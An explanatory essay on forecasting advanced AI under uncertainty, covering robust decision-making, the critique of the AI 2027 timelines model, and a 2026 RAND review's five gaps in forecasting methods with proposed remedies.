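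titotal made a similar recommendation in the critique of the *AI 2027* model, advising people to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland agrees but finds the advice hard to apply without numbers. He gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. If "extreme uncertainty" means that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, there is only a 0.3% chance of it arriving during a three-year degree. If it means taking AI companies' forecasts somewhat seriously, the chance might be 10%. Lifland is right that avoiding numbers doesn't avoid the judgement. The advice is still useful when a policy performs tolerably under both figures.

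Climate economists have applied the method on a larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 model structures from published research and finds the policy with the best expected value in each. It then tests every policy in all 100 models and chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret. This is a sensible compromise because it uses probabilities for parameters within a model but doesn't require a probability that each model is right.

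*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes robust decision-making for AI, partly because companies' safety policies control their own releases but adapt poorly to shocks that affect everyone. A blog post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, reports finding no computer modelling of this kind for AI governance, although free software for it exists. The estimates of how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence come close to this kind of modelling, but they used closely related models. A broader test would run the same policy through models in which computing power is scarce, returns to research are weak and businesses adopt AI slowly.

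### What the RAND review found missing

Sarma and colleagues' April 2026 review recommends starting with measures that are useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems. Other measures should depend on what happens. Security rules should change as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous ability. Governments can expand help for workers as job losses appear, provided they have set up the programmes in advance.

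The review also suggests signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, that share had reached 26% by August 2026. But the review advises against responding automatically to such signs, because AI has already passed many supposed milestones without much change in policy.

It identifies five gaps in current methods:

| Gap | Proposed remedy |
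|---|---|
| Small teams build influential models, and outsiders don't review them systematically | Independent replication, rival models and teams paid to find failures |
| Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI before it arrives | Forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away |
| Benchmarks wear out faster than researchers replace them | Permanent independent testing organisations that keep changing their tests |
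| No validated model connects AI's abilities to its effects on society | Models that include regulation, organisations and infrastructure |
| Nobody has real-time warning of rapid gains | Standard measures of AI's contribution to AI research |

The evidence for the third gap is especially clear. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to the experts' 90%. After that, the leading models' scores were too close to tell which model was better.

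On the second gap, the review describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, as they did in Todd's later comparison. That makes Todd's result less likely to be a fluke of one period, although progress in both periods was faster than most people expected.

Some work already addresses these gaps, but not as part of any permanent system. METR has assessed Anthropic only once, and titotal and Johnson checked the *AI 2027* model as individuals.

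The review has limitations. Sarma and colleagues say it isn't a systematic survey of the literature and that language models wrote most of the first draft, which people then checked and revised. The review largely assumes that AI investment and progress will continue and doesn't develop a scenario in which they stall. It warns about reflexivity but doesn't list it among the five gaps, even though researchers could study it by recording how spending and policy change after each prominent forecast.
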